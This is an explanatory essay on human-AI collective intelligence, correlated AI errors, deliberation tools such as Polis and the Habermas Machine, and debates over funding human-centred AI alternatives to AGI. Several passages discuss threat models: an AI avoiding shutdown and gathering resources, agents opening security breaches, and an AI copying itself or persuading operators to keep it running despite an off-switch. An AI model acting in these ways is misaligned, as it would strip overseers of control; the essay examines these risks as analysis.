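If 100 equally accurate people each make an estimate and their errors are unrelated, the typical error of their average is 10% of one person's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, it is 46%, and even a million people would only reduce it to about 45%.

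Groups that talk have other advantages. One engineer may know the riverbed and another the price of steel. If one estimates 7 and the other 13, they have a reason to compare their assumptions, and may find that one of them left out the foundations. But people who talk also copy one another, which makes their errors more alike. According to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people also like to pick the opinion they find most convincing, but rarely do better than a simple average.

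*AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) reviews research on why some groups do well across many kinds of task. Members of these groups tend to read other people's feelings well and share the talking evenly. The members' average intelligence and the intelligence of the cleverest member matter less than one might expect.

### When everyone asks the same AI

Suppose that each engineer consults the same AI, which answers 13, and moves their estimate halfway towards that answer. The estimates become 10, 10.5, 12, 12.5 and 13. The engineers are now off by 1.6 on average instead of 2.2, so the AI has helped them individually. But the group's average estimate is now 11.6, and its error has grown from 0.2 to 1.6. A manager who checked only individual accuracy would think the AI was a success.

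Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since people also choose the more tempting wrong answers. But the more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

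*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the forecasting errors of three older AI models had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 yes-or-no questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At that correlation, three forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates the problem, though, because two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias.

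Spiro also looked for signs that AI's errors had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus after ChatGPT's release, and found none. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and it measured the change only a few months after the release.

AI can also make people's errors less alike. In the cancer-diagnosis experiment in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had AI help during the task were more accurate, their remaining errors were more varied, and combining their diagnoses brought a larger gain. The AI may have corrected mistakes that many of them shared.

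Still, individuals have little reason to keep the group's judgements independent. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared model can look like the best choice to each organisation and still leave society worse off than varied, independent judgements would (recounted in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, 2026).

### Combining doctors with language models

One way to protect independence is to collect people's answers before they see the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version in which a person and an AI judge a case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In simulations using existing data from ten sets of decisions, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice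 and letting them decide.

The gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of these cases, while people who saw the AI's advice changed their minds in only 34%. When the AI was wrong, the tie-break method did 12 points worse than showing people the AI's advice.

The method amounts to a majority vote, so it stops helping once the AI is much better than the people. Suppose two people are each right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The vote is then right 83% of the time. If the AI is instead right 95% of the time, the vote is right only 89% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

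Giving more weight to more accurate sources reduces this problem. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this with 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had made of 2,133 written cases and ranked lists of possible diagnoses from five language models. A diagnosis earned one point for first place, half a point for second and so on. The researchers then weighted the points by how accurate doctors or that model had been on other cases.

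Groups that combined doctors and AI models made more accurate diagnoses than individual doctors, single models, groups of doctors or groups of models. The five models together outperformed 85% of the doctors, yet adding one doctor still improved the result. Doctors and models missed different diagnoses. When a model left out the correct diagnosis, an individual doctor named it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five doctors named it 55% to 65% of the time.

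This is the best evidence that groups of people and AI can find better answers than either can alone. This advantage may not last, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and the best of them gained least from the doctors. A doctor who can name 35% of the diagnoses a model misses could correct up to 14 cases in 100 if the model misses 40, but fewer than 2 if a newer model misses only 5. The cases were also chosen partly for their teaching value, and no real patients were involved.

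In this study, a formula combined the answers after they were given, so they never influenced one another. In the trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, single clinicians who worked through cases with an AI scored 82% to 85%, no better than the AI alone, which scored 90%. Some of the benefit of mixed groups comes from having more doctors. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that, without any AI, even two doctors' combined diagnoses were more accurate than those of individual doctors, and that accuracy kept improving with up to nine doctors.

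### The Habermas Machine

Political disagreements often have no correct answer to check against. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator for these disagreements, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16.

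About five people each write a short opinion in private. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election and shows the group the leading statements. The participants rank these themselves and criticise the winner, and the system writes new versions based on their criticism.

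In a direct comparison, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that AI beats professional mediators.

Agreement within groups also rose by an average of about 8 points, on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 100 (everyone on the same side). One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average change was equivalent to one person switching in every five groups. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions didn't converge. But opinions converged similarly when human mediators wrote the preferred statement, so the benefit may come from mediation rather than from AI.

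The system gave minority views more weight than their share of the group. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their views had a weight of about 36% in the revised statements. But the system didn't check facts, and participants heard no experts. In a trial with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The experiment can't show whether this view was better informed.

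Some critics doubt that agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection by the scholar Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus.

### Polis and public rules for AI

Polis, the software behind Taiwan's online consultations, looks for statements that people in different opinion groups support instead of writing a compromise. One way to score a statement is to multiply together the share of each group that agrees with it.

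Suppose one group has two thirds of the participants and another has one third. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one support a statement, it has 80% support overall and a score of 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.48. A statement with 75% support in both groups has less support overall but a higher score, 0.56. The scoring therefore favours statements that few people in either group oppose.

In 2015, a Taiwanese consultation used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. Uber's supporters and opponents agreed on points such as insurance, and the government drew on the results when it wrote new rules. By the organisers' count, the process had covered 26 issues by 2018, and more than 80% of them had led to government action. This is good evidence that such consultations can influence policy, but it doesn't show that the policies were better, because nobody ran the same consultations without Polis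 for comparison.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used Polis to let the public write rules for an AI model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, who contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275, and turned those with the highest scores across groups into a "constitution". They then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own rules.

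The model with the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions the researchers tested, and did equally well at language and mathematics. Experts might have achieved the same by writing similar rules. The stronger argument for the method is legitimacy, since the public had a say in how the model should behave. But the researchers chose which statements to remove and how many to keep, excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, and had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the rules.

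*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the objection that the process is a kind of majority rule. Scoring statements across groups partly addresses this, but the software found only two groups, so a minority too small to form its own group could still lose every time.

### Why faster individuals may not make a better team

Most people who use AI at work do so privately, even when they belong to a team. In a 2025 experiment at Procter & Gamble, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked employees to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than individuals without AI. Individuals with AI scored 0.37 above that same baseline and pairs with AI 0.39, so on average a colleague added almost nothing for someone who already had AI.

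How a team uses AI can also affect its results. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing company Gap Inc. Some pairs talked through a task and then had AI draft a document from the transcript. Their documents scored about 5 points lower on a 22-point scale, although differences in timing and in who dropped out make the cause uncertain.

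Sankaran and Banerjee, who work at Microsoft, then ran their own small trial. They gave three teams of four AI researchers 100 minutes and several AI tools to produce a research paper. The tools generated material faster than the teams could check it, and members worked in chats that their teammates couldn't see. One participant wrote that "AI is a multiplier for personal work, not team work." One team stopped using AI to design its experiment, where it could not have fixed a mistake in time.

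The paper's full title ends with "The AI worked. The research didn't", which overstates the evidence. Nobody measured individual output or scored the teams' papers, and no team worked without AI. Observers recorded what happened to only 6 of 33 AI outputs, possibly because they were too busy to record the rest. The paper acknowledges that time pressure or poor organisation could explain the problems, and concludes that researchers should test AI tools that connect teammates' work, reveal conflicts between their results and make the team check important claims together.

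### Is "collective superintelligence" made of people or of AI?

*Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence* (Kehler, Page and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for a more ambitious version of such tools. AI would take part in a group's discussion and organise what the group learns. People would compare options two at a time, and a statistical model would turn their choices into scores. The group would keep trying unfamiliar options to avoid settling too early on a poor one. Each component has been studied before, but the paper doesn't test whether the whole system works.

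Kehler is chief scientist of CrowdSmart.ai, a company that works on collective intelligence. A related appeal to governments and funders, *Three principles for growing an AI ecosystem* (Taylor, Kehler and colleagues, 2025), discloses that Kehler also co-founded a non-profit in the field.

Louis Rosenberg, the founder of Unanimous AI, promotes "collective superintelligence" in a guest post for VentureBeat. His system divides a crowd into small chat groups, and AI agents carry ideas from each group to its neighbours. In one test, 240 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar. The average of their separate guesses was off by 25%, and their answer after four minutes of discussion was off by 12%. This result comes from a single jar that the participants had already seen once, so it is weak evidence about harder problems. Rosenberg also has a commercial interest in the method.

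Other people use similar language for groups made only of AI. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) claims that an intelligence explosion is already under way, partly in AI agents that are beginning to divide and collaborate. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme criticises this line of argument, which holds that AI agents will achieve more together than alone because people do. He says that groups can also make their members more stupid, and that nobody knows which effect would be stronger among AI agents. He would rather researchers found out than relied on analogies with human society.

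The evidence on correlated errors supports his caution. A thousand copies of one model can divide up a large job, but they are poor at catching mistakes they all make. In Zöller and colleagues' study, combining five different models made the list of diagnoses more likely to include the correct one, but the first choice was only about as accurate as the best single model's. Adding doctors helped more because they made different mistakes from the models. Success with human groups is therefore weak evidence that groups of AI agents will succeed, and vice versa.

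### How large a group has anyone tested?

Studies with thousands of participants may still test only small groups. Tessler and colleagues' experiments involved 5,734 people, but the AI never combined more than about five opinions at once.

| Method | Most people combined in one result | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-break between a person and an AI | 2, plus one AI | Accuracy |
| Doctors and language models | 5, plus five AIs | Accuracy |
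| Habermas Machine | About 5 | Agreement and satisfaction |
| Linked chat groups | 240 | Accuracy, on one question |
| Public rules for an AI model | 1,002 | Public influence, and less bias in the model |

Voting on short statements is easy to extend to large groups, but discussion is harder. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The Habermas Machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for groups of tables, and finally for everyone. Nobody has shown that this works. The final statement might be so bland that everyone could accept it, and a minority's view could be lost. For example, if 100 people shared an objection but sat one to a table, every table's statement might leave it out, and the objection would never reach the next stage.

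*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, a consultation could overstate how much the public agrees.

Even willing participants have limited time to read, write and come back for another round. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This could include far more people, but the discussion would take place among AIs. If every representative ran on the same model and that model misinterpreted what farmers wanted, it could misrepresent all the farmers at once.

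## Does the prospect of AGI strengthen or weaken the case for human-centred alternatives?

A city can use Polis to settle a dispute about taxis whether AGI is two years away or fifty. Some advocates of human-centred AI argue that the prospect of AGI nevertheless makes such work urgent. Their argument has four premises:

1. There is a real chance that AGI will arrive soon.
2. Fully autonomous general systems would bring grave risks.
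3. Less autonomous systems could provide most of the same benefits.
4. Those systems won't be ready in time unless somebody funds them now.

The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defends all four. Most other advocates need only some of them. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, ask funders to turn away from autonomous general intelligence, but they doubt that AGI is a coherent goal. The economist Glen Weyl, who co-wrote that paper, returned to the subject in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026). Mitchell and colleagues and Matteucci and colleagues are mainly concerned with the risks of autonomy.

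| Advocates | When they expect AGI | What they warn against | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siddarth and colleagues | They reject the question | Machines that replace people and concentrate power | Different research funding and policy |
| Matteucci and colleagues | Plausibly within decades | Capable AI that makes long-range plans of its own | Rules that steer developers away from it |
| Aguirre | Within years | AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable at once | Legal limits, and public investment in Tool AI |
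| Mitchell and colleagues | They give no date | Agents that write and run code without constraints | Reliable human control, and ways to verify it |
| Weyl and colleagues | They give no date | Institutions that can't keep up with AI | Large investments in institutions |

### The argument for acting now

In March 2025, Aguirre based the first premise on the growth in computing power, the beliefs of company leaders and AI's increasing role in its own development. He also cited Metaculus forecasts of a 25% chance of AGI within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five, depending on the definition. He overstated expert agreement when he wrote that the vast majority of experts no longer found it tenable to place AGI decades away. A year later, the median expert on the LEAP panel still gave a date of 2050. But the argument requires only a real chance of AGI arriving soon, and even LEAP's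 forecasts imply about 5% before 2032. Whether 5% is enough depends on how much harm AGI could do.

Aguirre is most worried about AI that combines autonomy, generality and high capability. A self-driving car is autonomous, GPT-4 was general, and AlphaFold is highly capable at one task. He thinks an AI with all three traits could replace people wholesale, and that nobody could control it once it far exceeded human ability. Even if it did exactly what its owners wanted, it could give a few companies or governments enormous power over everyone else.

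Matteucci and colleagues explain that planning adds to the danger because avoiding shutdown and gathering resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal. Resources and capability could also reinforce each other, since more resources would make the AI more capable, and a more capable AI would better understand how to gain power. They call the traits behind this behaviour "Property X". They admit that it has no agreed definition and no direct measure, which would make it hard to write into law.

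Mitchell and colleagues examined what happens to 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy, as people hand more control to AI agents. The risk is clearest for security. When an agent is less autonomous, its developers decide what code it can run, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code could open a breach that its developers did not foresee.

They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. Those people had independent evidence to check, which someone approving a coding agent's hundredth request usually lacks.

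Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit. This is hard to reconcile with their own analysis, which lists efficiency and assistance among the benefits that can grow with autonomy. Their conclusion has also become harder to defend since coding agents began to speed up AI research. Full autonomy does have benefits, though its risks could still outweigh them.

For the third premise, Matteucci and colleagues argue that AI tools low in Property X should speed up any task on which people have already made progress together, such as drug discovery, fusion power and the diagnosis of disease. They expect to give up more in long-term strategic planning, some military operations and autonomous scientific discovery. Giving up autonomous discovery could be a serious loss, since many of the largest hopes for AGI depend on it doing science faster than people can direct it.

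Aguirre replies that the world already has nuclear physicists and can give them better tools instead of building artificial ones. He accepts that some cures would come later and that this would be a real loss. But he argues that people can still build AGI once they know how to do it safely, and may not get a second chance if they rush. He adds that almost everyone would still share in the rewards. That is true only if the wait is short. About 60 million people die each year, so if the wait lasted 20 years, more than a billion people would die before the rewards arrived.

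The three of these works that discuss alternatives in detail all use AlphaFold as an example, but it is an unusually favourable case. Scientists had spent decades measuring protein structures, which gave AlphaFold plenty of data to learn from, and they could check its predictions by experiment. Few tasks in a hospital or a ministry have these advantages. In many of the experiments that paired people with AI, the pair did worse than the AI alone, so a funder can't assume that keeping people involved preserves most of the benefits.

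Tool AI may also be hard to keep as a tool. Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or capability tends to raise the other two. If a funder paid for a very capable general model that only answered questions, somebody else might add software that turned it into an agent.

The fourth premise is about what happens without deliberate funding. Aguirre describes AI that could mediate disputes between large groups, or let officials "talk to a city" by questioning a synthesis of millions of residents' views. He thinks current AI could do this, but that neither time nor market incentives will produce the tools. Weyl and colleagues say much the same about institutions. They call preparing schools, courts and governments for AI "reverse alignment", as opposed to making AI fit human values. They write that it gets a tiny fraction of what companies spend on making AI more capable, though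 they give no figure.

They also point out that institutions took decades to adapt to industrialisation and electricity. Computing has had both long and short lead times. Siddarth and colleagues describe how Douglas Engelbart began a project in 1962 to build computers that would extend people's abilities. He demonstrated windows and the mouse six years later, and the Macintosh brought them to a mass market in 1984, 22 years after he started. In Taiwan, civic hackers used tools that helped to defuse a political crisis in 2014, and by the following year the government was using them in its consultation on Uber.

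A high chance of AGI by 2032 is a reason to doubt a project that takes 22 years, not a reason to hurry it. The first and fourth premises are therefore in tension, because earlier AGI makes alternatives more urgent but leaves time to finish fewer of them.

### Advocates who don't need a date

Siddarth and colleagues avoid making AGI their target. Many of them think it is too poorly defined to oppose, and worry that opposing it would make it look like a meaningful goal. They object that AI companies already judge machines by how well they compete with people, prize machines that work without people, and leave the important decisions to a small group of engineers.

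Their main theoretical point is that intelligence is social. Early humans made very slow technological progress until they could communicate and remember as a group, so a machine that works alone is a poor model of what makes people intelligent. They also argue that an autonomous system is especially likely to pursue a measurable target at the expense of what people wanted. For example, a system told to maximise clicks may promote whatever makes people angry.

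Much of their evidence is economic, including an estimate that automation accounts for 50% to 70% of the rise in American wage inequality since the 1970s. But they acknowledge that this automation didn't rely on today's AI methods. The estimate is a good reason to care about the direction of technology, but it provides little evidence about AGI in particular.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) adds support to the doubts about AGI as a concept by showing that every definition contains a judgement about what matters. OpenAI's definition counts economically valuable work. Another test is whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed sending a machine into an average American home to make coffee. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that the public should help decide which kinds of machine intelligence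 are worth building. That seems right, but a vague concept can still refer to something dangerous. An AI that outperformed nine out of ten professionals at their jobs would matter a great deal, even if people disagreed about whether to call it AGI.

Weyl goes further, arguing that superintelligence already exists. In a November 2025 talk, he said that corporations, democracies and religions can all do things that individuals can't, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. One of his examples is Kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing in which factories gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process so they could improve their own part of it. Weyl thinks AI separated from people is dangerous because it lacks their feedback, and less useful because it isn't part of how they work.

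The following month he set out research that could help, including tests of whether ranking systems designed to bring people together still work in different political environments. Columbia's Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and Its Social* reports that he wants researchers to treat AI as a problem of democratic design. This is a useful way to think about what to build, but it doesn't show that AI will keep needing people. Although a company can do more than any of its employees, an AI might still do more than the company.

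By mid-2026, Weyl and colleagues were also warning that AI is improving far faster than institutions can adapt, and they shared much of the concern about its exponential progress. This is a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on AGI, only on AI continuing to improve at something like its present rate. Weyl founded or helps to lead several organisations that work on human-centred alternatives, so he has an interest in seeing them funded.

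### Will AGI make the alternatives obsolete?

Any project built around the limits of today's AI will become obsolete, and AGI could make many of them obsolete at once. A course that teaches charity workers to write better prompts loses its value once AI responds well to ordinary wording, and software that catches a chatbot's arithmetic errors is worthless once the chatbot stops making them.

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider anticipated this objection in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He conceded that machines would eventually dominate intellectual work, but expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main advances together. A study group advising the US Air Force had estimated that machines wouldn't do much militarily important thinking on their own until 1980. Licklider thought this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it,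 though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He later ran the defence research office that funded Engelbart and the ARPANET, which grew into the internet.

In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Karpathy (2023) takes the same lesson from the essay, that the period in which computers mainly assist people may be temporary but still long enough to be worth working on. It has lasted 66 years so far. But Licklider's plan needed five years of development before anyone could benefit. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027 or 2028, a similar project started today would not be ready before the period ended.

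A project that helps people decide what they want is less likely to become obsolete, because people don't have to outperform AI to choose their own aims. Some results also remain useful after the original reason for funding them no longer applies. Licklider supported computer networks to help people work with machines, and today's AI companies also depend on those networks.

A more radical version of the objection is that AGI would control what happens next, making today's laws, elections and public consultations irrelevant. This is possible, but it would be an equally good reason not to fund universities, hospitals or almost anything else with long-term benefits, apart from work on AGI itself. The objection also assumes that people will have lost or given up their authority, which some human-centred projects are meant to prevent.

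### Should AI safety come first?

A foundation that expects AGI within two years could spend its money on making AGI safe or on persuading governments to slow it down. Finding a better way to consult residents about housing seems less urgent by comparison. If the foundation is confident in its forecast, it has no good reason to choose most human-centred projects over work on AGI, and a five-year project to improve medical decisions would be a poor use of its money.

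Some human-centred projects are also safety projects, so the prospect of AGI does not necessarily weaken the case for them. Mitchell and colleagues call for reliable ways to override AI agents and for tests that show whether agents stay within their limits. Matteucci and colleagues want to steer developers towards AI with less Property X, partly to give alignment researchers more time. They compare the choice to climate policy, where a country can capture carbon, switch to cleaner energy or use less energy, and would be wise to do all three.

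Weyl and colleagues add that even a perfectly aligned AI could do serious harm in a society that wasn't ready for it. A government could use an obedient AI to monitor its citizens much more cheaply. Courts and rights of appeal would have to become stronger at the same time, which alignment research doesn't achieve.

The case also depends on what other funders are doing. If they all plan for AGI to arrive soon, a project that would help if it came in 2045 may get no funding, even though many forecasters consider that date quite possible. A foundation could then do more good by funding a neglected long-term project than by adding a little to a crowded field.

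Siddarth and colleagues have a more fundamental objection to putting safety first. They consider work on AI ethics and safety crucial as long as companies pursue autonomous AI, but fear that this work can make the pursuit look legitimate. They compare such work to making the aristocracy of pre-revolutionary France more diverse. The comparison makes sense only if society has a realistic chance of choosing a different path.

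### Would anyone stop building AGI?

Engelbart's project is an awkward precedent for people who want to replace AGI as a goal. According to Siddarth and colleagues, he hoped to produce demonstrations impressive enough to counteract the appeal of early AI. His work transformed personal computing, but interest in AI kept growing. A funder today could likewise pay for an excellent alternative without delaying AGI at all.

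Matteucci and colleagues warn against AI that can plan and act alone, but acknowledge that companies and governments have strong incentives to build it. Such AI may be worth more in business and in war, especially when competitors have it too. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, adds that scaling up AI favours huge data centres and centralised control. It also warns that critics who refuse to engage with AI, or to admit what it can do, lose their influence over it. Advocates of human-centred alternatives who dismiss AGI as incoherent run this risk.

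Aguirre doesn't expect the alternatives to win by themselves, so he wants governments to limit the computation used to train an AI to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and the computation used to run it to 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Companies that built AI combining all three dangerous traits would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody could prove they were at fault. A company could avoid this strict liability by showing that its AI was weak, narrow or passive, or that it was safe and controllable. Tool AI would therefore carry less legal risk.

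In this plan, alternatives help make the limits acceptable, because voters may be more willing to forbid AGI if doctors can still use AI to find new treatments. But the alternatives then depend on governments passing and enforcing the limits. Aguirre expects caps on computation to become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. His training cap was higher than the computation used to train any company's model by early 2025, but the longer governments wait, the more likely such a cap would ban products people already use.

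This objection matters much less for projects that aren't meant to stop AGI. A tool that helps a city council make better decisions can do so whatever AI companies build.

### If the alternatives are good, why mention AGI?

If a consultation tool leads to better laws, a government should pay for it whether or not AGI is coming. Siddarth and colleagues could accept this, since their case rests on present harms and missed opportunities. Citing the prospect of AGI to justify such a tool may only make an ordinary project sound urgent.

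Still, the date of AGI can change how valuable a good project is. Weyl and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which would let people prove online that they are unique human beings without revealing who they are. These would already be useful against fake accounts, and would become more useful as AI made convincing fakes cheaper. AGI could produce such fakes in vast numbers. By contrast, a training programme that prepares radiologists for a 30-year career becomes less valuable if AI will do most of their work in ten years.

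How soon AGI arrives also affects how carefully people can build alternatives. Weyl and colleagues describe India's biometric identity system, which covers more than 1.3 billion people and helped bring banking to hundreds of millions. But when the system failed to recognise people, some of the poorest lost their food rations or pensions. A personhood credential introduced in a hurry could shut people out in the same way, which is a reason to start trials before anyone urgently needs one.

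In a policy brief for Harvard's Ash Center, Lazar and Pascal give another reason not to wait. The people trying to build AGI expect to succeed in two to five years, and the public may miss its chance to shape what they do, even if AGI is a long way off. Lazar and Pascal also ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. Their argument supports an early public debate about AGI, but it doesn't show which tools, if any, a foundation should fund to help that debate.

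### Replacing AGI, preparing for it and living with it

A funder might want a human-centred project to replace AGI as a goal, to improve people's decisions during the transition to AGI, or to keep people in authority afterwards. The prospect of AGI affects the case for each differently.

The most ambitious proposal for replacing AGI is Aguirre's "Apollo project" for controllable and trustworthy AI, his alternative to a government race for AGI. It would include a national programme in which American research agencies used AI to speed up science. If scientists with AI tools made rapid progress against disease, it would be harder to argue that the world needs AGI for the same purpose.

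If AGI is likely to arrive early, this programme is more important but less likely to succeed. The programme would need years to produce results, and governments would have to restrain AI companies in the meantime. It would also cost far more than most foundations could afford. A foundation could pay for a smaller test, such as whether scientists using narrow tools can match autonomous agents on the same research problem. If the scientists did much worse, the third premise of the argument for urgency would be harder to defend.

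One example of the second purpose is a public consultation on what AI should be allowed to do in hospitals. A government could run it on Polis within months, so it could influence decisions even if AGI arrived in three years. Similar methods already work on a large scale. X's Community Notes adds a note to a misleading post only if people with different perspectives rate the note helpful. Weyl and colleagues report that these notes roughly halve resharing of the posts they annotate.

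If AGI arrives early, there will be fewer years to use a consultation's results, but the decisions made in those years may matter more. Funders should therefore consider the date when choosing which questions to fund. A consultation about whether to slow AI down might deserve some of the money meant for AI safety, while one about taxi fares has little claim to it.

The prospect of AGI most clearly strengthens the case for projects meant to keep people in authority after it arrives. One example is an off-switch for which researchers would describe the AI system precisely and prove mathematically that a person can always shut it down. Aguirre says that researchers can already prove simple properties of quite short programs, and hopes that AI will help them prove more complicated ones. Such a switch would be worth much less if AI never became powerful enough to be hard to stop, so AGI would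 make it more valuable rather than obsolete.

However, researchers would have to finish the switch before AGI arrived, and developers would have to install it. A company in a close race might refuse if the switch made its AI slower or more expensive. The proof would also cover only the system that the researchers had described, so it couldn't rule out that somebody had copied the AI to another computer, or that the AI would persuade its operators to leave it running. And the switch would be of little use without a court, regulator or elected government that could still order its use.

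## Would companies and markets build these systems without special funding?

Companies pay for many human-centred systems without encouragement. Software firms buy assistants that write code for programmers to check, and hospitals buy software that marks suspicious scans for a radiologist. A foundation's money matters most where companies and customers won't pay. For example, a company might refuse to install an off-switch that slowed its AI down.

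### Where the large sums go

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Much of it pays for AI data centres. The total is nearly three times that of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Fitzgerald thinks it will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027, although Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash in the third quarter than they brought in.

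The companies that train the best-known models have much smaller revenues, but these are growing very quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of the year. By the end of October, Anthropic's alone was about $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

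OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion in early October, but OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment, but OpenAI counts only its own share for some sales of this kind. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's annualized revenue would be about $70 billion (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

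Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects about half of that cost to come before the end of 2030. It will need customers to use far more AI than they do now. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's agents use more computing than its other products. A company that charges by usage may therefore earn more from an agent that works for hours than from a person who asks a few questions.

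OpenAI and Anthropic both want AI to take over more of their own research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In September it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

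None of these totals measures spending on replacing people. A data centre can run an agent that does an accountant's job or a tutor that helps somebody become an accountant, and its owner may not know in advance which it will run. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) acknowledge in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that there is no authoritative estimate of how AI investment divides between replacing people and helping them.

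### Who pays for human-centred work?

The largest charitable effort is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations announced in October 2025. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* sets out the five-year plan, which averages $100 million a year. The four technology companies together spend that much on capital projects in little more than an hour.

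| Who pays | Amount | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years, announced in 2025 | Work on democracy, education, labour, the arts and security |
| Investors in the start-up humans& | $480 million in January 2026 | AI that helps people work together |
| US National Science Foundation | $20 million over five years from 2023 | One research institute on AI for public decisions, such as disaster response |
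| OpenAI | $1 million in 2023 | Ten experiments in giving the public a say in AI's rules |
| Future of Life Foundation | $25,000 to $50,000 a person in 2025 | A 12-week fellowship on AI for human reasoning |

These are examples, so their sum isn't a total for the field, and some of the money pays for things other than building systems. In May 2026 Humanity AI gave its first $8 million to organisations and set aside $10 million for an open call, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for the Pulitzer Center, to help journalists report on AI, and for TechEquity, to hold the technology industry to account. This work may well be valuable, but it won't produce a better tool for doctors or city councils.

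The US government spends more. It invested close to $3 billion a year in AI research and development between 2022 and 2024, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. That total covers all AI research, so only part of the money went to human-centred work.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that humans& raised its $480 million at a $4.48 billion valuation when it was three months old and had about 20 staff. One start-up raised almost as much in a single round as ten foundations had promised over five years. A foundation that gave $1 million to a similar start-up would hardly change what gets built.

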